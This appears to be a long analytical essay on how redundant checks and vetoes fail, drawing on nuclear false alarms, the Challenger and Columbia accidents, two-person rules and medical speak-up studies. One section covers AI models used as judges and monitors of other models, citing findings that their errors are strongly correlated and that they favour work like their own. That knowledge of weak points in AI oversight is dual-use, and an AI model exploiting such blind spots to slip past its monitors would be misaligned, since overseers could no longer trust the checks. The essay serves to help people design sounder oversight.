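Officers had several reasons to disbelieve the numbers. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the screens at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so NORAD could tell the other command posts that it had detected no attack. The alert still lasted 33 minutes, and a flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false missiles appeared again and the bomber crews restarted their engines. That alert lasted 17 minutes, although NORAD had rejected the data almost at once.

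Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been "in no way" close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the error and prevented any irrevocable reaction. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents, is more critical of the response. The officers could see from the sensors that there was no attack, but they kept following checklists in response to random numbers. The 2023 account finds no good reason for convening senior officers on 3 June, when everyone already thought the data false. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer convened them to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

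The decision threshold helps show which parts of this response were reasonable. Starting a bomber's engines is reversible and does fairly little harm, while leaving the bombers on the ground in a real attack could mean losing them. At a 1 per cent chance of attack, starting the engines is worthwhile if a needless start does less than one ninety-ninth of the harm of being caught unprepared. That supports the first alert on 3 June. The alert on 6 June is harder to defend, because NORAD was deliberately recreating the conditions of the fault and the sensors detected nothing. Precautions can also alarm the other side. After the November incident the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might respond with one of their own, a possibility that should be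 included in H.

Afterwards NORAD changed the format of its test messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending to others. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of attack. It now told him that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. Brown also told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

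The 2023 account describes a hypothetical case in which the false numbers were an assessment by a sophisticated AI program. A phone call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the program had produced the assessment. In 1980 the officers could at least compare the number on the screen with the raw data.

### Petrov and the satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov checked warnings from Soviet satellites. As he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the screen showed the word "launch" and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then reported four more launches.

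In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think the satellite probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above an American missile base. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out natural light, but near the equinox the sun, the base and the satellite lined up. The satellites were new and were meant to give leaders perhaps 30 minutes of warning, instead of the 15 or so that radar gave.

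Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered the staff calling him for information, although in some versions of the story he kept the alarm from his superiors. He learned he was right only after 23 minutes passed without an explosion.

He gave several reasons for his decision over the years, some better than others. One was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This inference is sound if a real attack would almost certainly have been massive, but he could not check that belief about American plans. Another was that the alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks so cleanly that he found it suspicious. Passing them is hardly evidence of a false alarm, although the checks could not correct for a satellite that registered sunlight as a rocket.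 RFE/RL also reports that he distrusted the recently installed system and quotes him as having "a funny feeling in my gut".

Petrov also relied on the radars, which had not confirmed the launches. He knew them to be more reliable than the satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), but they could detect missiles only well after launch. If a missile took about 30 minutes to arrive and the radars gave 15 minutes' warning, the lack of a radar detection was no evidence of a false alarm for roughly the first 15 minutes, but strong evidence after that. Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and never claimed to have been sure.

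### Safety or luck

In the American alarms, officers recognised the warnings as false mainly because they could see working sensors that showed no attack. They judged well, but the comparison was fairly easy, so these cases are weaker proof that human judgement prevents disasters than people often suggest. Without the second source of data, the November display would have been very hard to reject, because it simulated a realistic attack. Petrov had much less to go on, and his case is better evidence for the value of individual judgement. It is also evidence of how much depended on the individual, since he believed that any of his colleagues, who unlike him had only a military education, would have reported an attack.

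Such a report would not necessarily have started a war, though nobody can test this. Petrov could not launch anything, and several levels of command stood between him and the leaders who could. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on the country's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars anyway. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, which made B relatively small. But Petrov thought that nobody above him would have questioned his report, and Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate.

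The record is biased because we can study only the alarms that the world survived. If one had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about the mistake. Three alarms are also very few. If officers and leaders had a 63 per cent chance of failing in each episode, they would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting through all three, so three successes cannot exclude even a failure rate of one in two. Secrecy also makes the record less complete. The 1983 alarm became public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the National Security Archive's 2012 publication was the first to reveal the alarm of 28 May 1980.

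There is some doubt about how close the American alarms came to the president. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 incoming Soviet missiles, then a second raising the number to 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before he meant to wake Carter, he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. In either case, checking other sensors again showed that the alarm was false.

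Brown saw the alarms as evidence of safety. He accepted that false alerts would happen again but told Carter that the people reading the data would leave "no chance" of an irretrievable act. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this confidence was misplaced because circumstances could easily have been worse. A false alarm might have coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and officers might then have sent the bombers into the air or done something worse. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980 Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to follow such an unusual path that senior American officers held a conference. Less than three months later the chip failed. Sagan also thought that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes because they did not want to admit faults in the organisation. Marshall Shulman,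 a senior adviser at the State Department, complained at the time of "complacency" about false alerts.

None of the American alarms reached the president, and several more steps would have had to go wrong before a launch, so it is misleading to call each one a narrowly avoided war. But Brown's "no chance" went well beyond his evidence. The alarms had tested the early stages of the system, where officers compare a display with the sensors, but not how a president would decide within a few minutes when the sensors appeared to agree. The alarms had also continued, according to *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony that congressional auditors at GAO gave about four years after the chip failure.

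## Adding checks that fail independently

The officers who rejected the American false alarms could compare the display with a second source of data. An organisation that adds a second reviewer to an irreversible decision hopes for similar protection. The amount of protection depends on the rule for combining the two opinions and on how often both reviewers make the same mistake.

### Both must agree, or either may act

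Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, showed that the way an organisation arranges the people who judge its projects affects how their errors combine. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one of these people can approve it alone.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 5 per cent of bad acts and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of good ones. If their errors are independent, the possible rules give these results:

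| Rule | Bad acts approved | Good acts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two must agree | 0.25% | 19% |
| Either of two may act | 9.75% | 1% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Two independent reviewers both approve a bad act with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. They both approve a good act with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so they block 19 per cent of good acts.

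Compared with letting either reviewer act, requiring both to agree stops another 9.5 of every 100 bad acts but blocks another 18 of every 100 good ones, so it is not always the safer choice. If half of all proposals are good, requiring agreement is better when a wrongful action is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful inaction (18 / 9.5). If nine in ten are good, a wrongful action has to be more than about 17 times as bad, because there are many more good proposals to block. An organisation that mostly receives sound proposals should therefore work out what a second signature will block before requiring one.

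Requiring two of three reviewers to agree reduces both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer. This calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent.

### When checks fail together

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly approve 5 per cent of bad acts, and a tenth of those approvals come from a shared cause, such as a misleading report that both of them read. The shared cause makes both approve 0.5 per cent of bad acts. Each also wrongly approves 4.5 per cent for separate reasons, and these errors coincide on about 0.2 per cent of bad acts (0.045 × 0.045). Both reviewers therefore wrongly approve about 0.7 per cent of bad acts, compared with 0.25 per cent if all their errors were independent. A third reviewer who reads the same report lowers this to about 0.51 per cent, but adding more such reviewers cannot lower it below 0.5 per cent.

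*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups of AI agents, gives the same limit for majority votes. Each voter fails with probability ε, and with probability ρ all the voters share one outcome. The vote then fails with probability

ρε + (1 − ρ) × P

where P is the chance that a majority would fail if they voted independently. As long as ε is below one half, P shrinks towards zero as voters join, but ρε stays the same.

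Shared causes matter even more when the event is rare. In the earlier example of two missile sensors, each gave a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, and two independent alarms meant about a 99 per cent chance of a real attack. If one false alarm in ten affects both sensors, a double false alarm happens about once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 100 million, and the chance that two alarms mean a real attack falls to about 9 per cent. Adding a third sensor with the same shared fault would not raise that chance.

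Two alarms would indicate a 90 per cent chance of attack only if the sensors shared no more than about one false alarm in a thousand. Nobody could confirm that from experience, because a sensor with this error rate would take more than 1,100 years to produce a thousand false alarms. The designer has to look for shared parts instead, as American investigators did when they traced the false missile warnings of 1980 to a computer chip.

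Reviewers can also fail together when they have nothing in common except the case in front of them. Suppose one bad proposal in ten looks convincing, and two reviewers each wrongly approve 41 per cent of these but only 1 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer then approves 5 per cent of bad proposals overall. If their errors were independent, both would approve the same bad proposal 0.25 per cent of the time, but in this example they do so 1.7 per cent of the time, nearly seven times as often.

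In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed in 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, so programmers who worked separately made mistakes in the same places. Voting among such programs can still help, but much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

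### People checking people

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) reports that he could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters, which confirmed their number but not their identity. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

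Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, where the rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. For 3,296 of these, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by stating the dose before the second had worked it out. Only 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1 per cent, received an independent check.

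Among doses that required a double check, those that received one were not significantly less likely to involve an error, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include a useful benefit or a small harm. This is evidence against double-checking as it is usually done, but 36 independent checks are far too few to show what independent checking would achieve. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it. The nurses may have paid more attention because the check was their own idea, or those who chose to check may have been more careful already.

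Two people can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same machine. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task, using an automated aid that sometimes failed. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem the aid did not report, and as likely to follow its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still missed unreported problems. So a hospital cannot assume that two doctors looking at the same AI output will catch its errors more reliably than one.

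### Sagan's warning and Bunn's reply

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure, and described three ways in which redundancy can backfire.

One is a hidden shared failure introduced by the extra component. In Sagan's example, adding an engine to an aircraft makes it less likely that all the engines will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, an extra guard can be working for the attackers. If one guard in a thousand would do so, a force of five has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including at least one such guard, and a force of fifty about 5 per cent.

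Adding people can also lead to shirking, where each person takes less care because someone else will do the job. In the example of two reviewers who must agree, each one's rate of wrong approvals would have to rise from 5 to more than 22 per cent before the pair did worse than one careful reviewer. Care would have to decline a lot to reach that rate, but a second reviewer who signs whatever the first has signed exceeds it.

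The third problem is overcompensation, or taking greater risks because the system seems safer. With the shared cause described above, a second reviewer reduces wrong approvals from 5 to 0.7 per cent. If the organisation then felt safe enough to consider seven times as many dangerous proposals, it would carry out about as many bad acts as before.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force to test these ideas. Shared failures made security worse as the force grew, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation did not itself cause this decline, but it left the system more vulnerable to a shared failure. The simulation is weak evidence about real guards because it assumed that infiltration becomes more likely as the force grows and that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed, and these assumptions account for much of the result.

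In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that planners should not treat guards as identical machine parts, and added that a rushed expansion could mean tired guards and weaker background checks. But he pointed out that adding guards can also make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. A larger force can also use a two-person rule for critical tasks. A single traitor who would be a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers probably wouldn't be one among twenty.

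Bunn also showed how much Sagan's illustration depended on its assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The force is most effective with two guards, at about 84 per cent, and is useless with six. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, it quickly approaches 100 per cent.

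Neither writer had data to show which model was right. Bunn proposed collecting it from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site. He recommended that people outside the guard force design them, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. But guards know when an exercise is happening, so they may not shirk that day. Bunn's reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether more guards usually help, but Sagan's argument still gives designers a reason to ask what problems each new check might cause.

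### What two keys protect against

American crews for land-based nuclear missiles work under a two-person rule. When a launch order arrives, both officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. If they agree that the order is genuine, they turn their launch keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must also verify the code and turn its keys, so a launch requires four people.

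The rule protects well against one officer who is malicious or careless. If one officer in 10,000 would try to launch without a valid order, the chance that two independent officers would both do so is one in 100 million. The protection is weaker if one officer can persuade or threaten the other, though it is harder to persuade or threaten a crew in another location.

All four officers check whether the launch order is authentic, but this does not protect against a genuine order that is mistaken. A president who believed a false alarm would send an authentic order, and the officers' agreement would add nothing to the evidence of an attack, because none of them has examined that evidence. No second person is required to agree with the president's decision. In the 1970s Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

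The rule also makes wrongful inaction more likely. If each of the four officers had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a valid order, at least one would do so 3.9 per cent of the time. Unless another crew could take over, the missiles would then not be launched.

The Air Force's two-person rule requires each person to know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. Other two-person rules can lack this requirement. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the airliner. Many airlines then required a cabin crew member to enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. A flight attendant can open the door for the captain, but may not notice a wrong setting on the controls. German airlines had dropped the rule by 2017.

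### One AI model checking another

Many organisations use one language model to check another's work because people cannot review everything the models produce. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so one may not be an independent check on the other.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. In another comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did the more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found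 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Those figures describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. The more important figure for a designer is how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. On one set of questions, each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8 per cent, a second judge would therefore repeat about six in ten of the first one's mistakes, instead of fewer than one in ten.

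The correlation between these models' errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. If two reviewers each wrongly approved 5 per cent of bad acts and their errors were this correlated, requiring both to approve would still let through about 2.9 per cent of bad acts, compared with 0.25 per cent if their errors were independent.

A standard formula converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

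n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models, and the ten judges together were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The formula measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine somewhat older models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected from independent voters of the same accuracy. These results may somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the "right" answer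 was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the items. Human annotators were equivalent to more independent judges, about 4 to 5.8, but they weren't fully independent either.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not show which one was right.

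Choosing models from different companies is not a reliable way to get independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers had about the same error correlation (0.42) as Google's Gemini models had with one another (0.40). In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether the way models write is a better guide, using a file-compression program to measure how much structure two models' texts share. Among 38 models, pairs whose texts shared less structure tended to fail together less often on all ten sets of test questions. The relationship was modest, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

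Models may also be poor judges of work that resembles their own. Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined models that check whether long pieces of work meet a list of requirements, and found that the models made different errors. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was too strict and tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Models' errors may differ more on open-ended checking than on multiple-choice questions,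 where the models can all choose the same plausible wrong answer.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a model from another company raised the figure to 56.7 per cent, which still left more than four errors in ten undetected. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's strongest model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was small and run by one researcher, who also found some of the older records unreliable and excluded one batch.

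A model can sometimes check its own work usefully if it has something new to examine. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker can compare several attempts at the same task, focus on one claim, or look up a source that the first attempt never consulted. But a blind spot can survive if nobody examines the claim or the evidence cannot settle it. A designer can therefore expect more from a model that runs a new test than from one that rereads the same material and gives another opinion. Until someone has measured how often two models fail together on the task, their agreement should count for little more than one model's answer.

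### Building independence into a process

The most direct way to make two checks independent is to give them different data. Before an engineer deletes a database, one person might look it up in the company's inventory while another checks the access logs for recent use. An outdated inventory would then mislead only the first person. If the second person worked from the first person's summary, one mistake could mislead both. The reviewer should therefore collect evidence from its source wherever possible.

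Checking by different methods helps when there is only one set of data. A pharmacist can calculate a dose from a patient's weight, while a colleague compares the result with the usual range for that age. Knight and Leveson's programs show why using separate people is not enough. The students worked apart, but they all solved the same problem from the same specification. If a specification is wrong, every program that follows it correctly will be wrong too. At least one check should test whether the specification describes what people need.

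A blinded second judgement is one that the reviewer makes before seeing the first. Software can enforce this by hiding the first answer until the second person has entered theirs, including when the other reader is an AI, as in some breast-screening programmes. Blinding takes more time because both people have to do the whole job, which may be one reason so few nurses in Westbrook's study did it. An organisation may have to reserve it for acts it cannot undo. It should decide in advance what happens when the reviewers disagree, because otherwise the more senior person's judgement may prevail.

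Two reviewers have the same reason to overlook a problem if the first controls the second's promotion, or if both receive a bonus when a project launches on time. The second reviewer should report to someone else and lose nothing by objecting. But rewarding every objection would encourage reviewers to block good actions.

Independence alone does not make a check worth having. Someone who vetoes proposals by tossing a coin is completely independent, but blocks half of the good proposals as well as half of the bad ones. AI panels involve a similar trade-off. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges on one set of questions to 3.8. The majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly more than with the six leading models alone, but less than the 93.3 per cent for a panel of only GPT,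 Claude and Grok.

An organisation can measure independence by planting known errors and recording which ones each reviewer misses. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 of 200 planted errors, and the second also misses 10 per cent overall. If their errors are independent, the second should miss about two of those 20. If she misses twelve, the two share a weakness, and the organisation should examine those twelve cases to identify it. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend estimating shared mistakes from a small set of trusted examples before relying on a panel of models.

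Planted errors will not reveal a rare shared fault like the chip failure in 1980. To find one, somebody has to list everything each check depends on, including its data, software, power supply and staff, and look for anything that appears on both lists.

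## Giving reviewers the power and time to stop a decision

A reviewer with independent evidence cannot stop a decision if others are free to ignore her, or if it will be carried out before she can make her case. The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented example. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, had argued against launching.

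### The night before the Challenger launch

Each booster consisted of segments joined end to end, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping. Rubber stiffens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared the effect to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He feared that a stiff first ring would seal too slowly, and by then the second ring might not seal at all. After the coldest launch up to that point, in January 1985, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), he had found that escaping gas had blackened the grease between them. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

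The Presidential Commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening from testimony. At 8.45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers began presenting their data by telephone to NASA managers in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. They recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, rejected their reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the discussion lasted about thirty minutes.

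During the break, Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. When the conference resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

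Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which neither he nor anyone else could have done. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that even a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of the six on Challenger's boosters held.

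This reversal mattered because waiting a day was far less bad than losing the shuttle and its crew. If the loss was 10,000 times as bad as the delay, launching was right only if the extra risk was below about one in 10,000. The engineers therefore needed to show only a small chance of failure, and they had shown at least that.

They could also have made a stronger case from data they already had. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone objected that gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to rule out temperature as the cause, but that comparison left out the flights with no damage. Of the 24 earlier launches, all three below 61°F had damaged rings, compared with only four of the 21 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is about 2 per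 cent.

### Bad communication or a gradual change in standards

The commission blamed the way NASA made the decision. The senior officials who approved the launch never heard of Thiokol's objection, because Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager, chose not to pass it on. Mulloy telephoned one of those officials shortly after the conference about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals, which he considered settled at his own level. Marshall's director heard about the objection at five in the morning, but he was outside the launch decision chain and told nobody in it. The commission concluded that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

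The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. That may well be true, but few officials would have testified otherwise after seven deaths.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that over several years, engineers and managers had found damage the design did not allow for, studied it, decided there was still enough margin, and flown again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, and slightly worse damage then became acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the managers had not knowingly gambled with lives or broken rules to keep to a schedule. On the evening before the launch, the engineers were arguing against a position they had helped to establish, with less numerical evidence than NASA expected.

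Much of the commission's own evidence supports her. Since 1982 NASA had classified the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 damage to a ring led to a formal restriction on further launches, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. The booster project did not class the erosion of the rings as an anomaly, so it sent senior managers no anomaly reports about it. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying in normal temperatures. The commission's chapter on the history of the joint describes how NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

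The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the main fault was poor communication, a rule that every serious objection must reach the top would have helped. If Vaughan is right, senior officials might have heard the objection and still believed years of reviews that called the damage acceptable, so somebody would also have had to compare current practice with the original design standard. Both remedies seem necessary, but neither would have dealt with the pressure Lund described. Because Hardy had promised not to launch against Thiokol's advice, the company had something close to a veto, but its managers gave it up within an hour or so of their most important customer objecting.

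### NASA's technical authority

In January 2003, insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted military images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request, partly because foam had hit earlier shuttles without causing a disaster. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had once again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, and thought that foam strikes had become normal in much the way Vaughan had described. However, Vaughan had worked with the board, so its report does not independently confirm her theory.

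The board recommended a technical authority that would set the engineering requirements and decide on all waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA created such an authority after the accident and reorganised it in 2006. Engineering, safety and health specialists now each have a line of authority parallel to that of the programme's managers. If a specialist and a manager cannot agree, they take the dispute up both lines, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary.

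There is little public evidence of how well this works. The clearest test came in June 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded a "no-go" because more foam might break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International Space Station, so the main risk was to the vehicle. Discovery returned safely.

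This process was much better than the one in 1986, because the man who made the decision had heard the objection and everyone had considered which losses would be irreversible. The safe return is weak evidence about who was right, because a risky flight can also end well. The case also shows that the administrator could overrule the technical authority.

### Whether juniors challenge a dangerous order

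The right to object does little for people who are afraid to exercise it. Most experiments on this come from medicine, where researchers have an actor or a senior colleague make a dangerous mistake during a simulated emergency.

In *Errors During Resuscitation*, Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) gave 48 hospital teams a simulated infant with a dangerous heart rhythm. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered a drug at the wrong dose and by the wrong method, and half the teams followed the order. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013) found in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* that most anaesthesia trainees obeyed an order to give blood to a patient who had refused it for religious reasons. Most did not question the order even when the team was not hierarchical.

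In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) observed 59 students helping a doctor who kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient's oxygen level fell. All the students realised that the patient was in danger, but 21 (36 per cent) never directly challenged the doctor. On average, these 21 offered four suggestions or questions and read out the oxygen level five times, which was more than the students who did challenge him, but the doctor dismissed these hints.

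The doctor was also prepared to say that he was ultimately responsible for what happened. Some students backed away when they heard this. All 21 who failed to challenge him had heard it, but 28 others challenged him after hearing it, so it was not decisive. One told him, "we're all responsible for the patient's condition".

Among the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when a distressed relative was in the room, compared with six of 20 when the relative was absent. The researchers had expected the relative to distract the students and make them more obedient. Perhaps the relative's distress made the danger harder to ignore, or made it easier for the students to act on someone else's behalf.

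The senior person's behaviour seems to make a large difference to whether juniors speak up. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students assisted at a simulated operation. The surgeon told 28 of them, chosen at random, that their opinion was important, and told the other 27 to do what he said and save their questions. He later instructed all of them to cut tissue without first sealing it. In the encouraged group, 23 students (82 per cent) questioned the order and did not cut, compared with eight (30 per cent) in the other group.

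Results for training are less consistent. Some of Violato's students wrote beforehand about how obedience can cause medical errors and what they would do to prevent one, but this made no difference. In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, a randomly chosen half of 71 practising anaesthesiologists took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated emergency, and the rest took it afterwards. Those already trained did no better in any of three situations that called for an objection. But in *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017), trainees who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better than those who had only general teamwork training. An earlier workshop study, described in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, also found an improvement, but its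 participants knew that they would have opportunities to practise speaking up, whereas people facing a real mistake get no such notice.

Changing what leaders do may therefore be more useful than asking juniors to be braver. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a study of obstetricians, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the juniors. Changing the procedure can also help. In *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, surgical teams held structured briefings during operations, and several groups of staff then reported finding it easier to speak up. But these were the staff's own ratings, which were high from the start, and people who feel able to object may still not do so. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* reports that a simple procedure for taking concerns to a higher level seemed to help nurses, though the evidence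 came from a voluntary survey.

These were simulations, often with students, so the percentages will not apply to a rocket company or a military command. But the simulations suggest that the final question in the Challenger conference was a poor one. A general invitation to disagree requires someone to break a silence in front of their superiors. It would be better to ask each expert by name for a "go" or "no-go", and to agree beforehand on a phrase that means "stop" and that nobody can mistake for a suggestion.

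### Designing a veto

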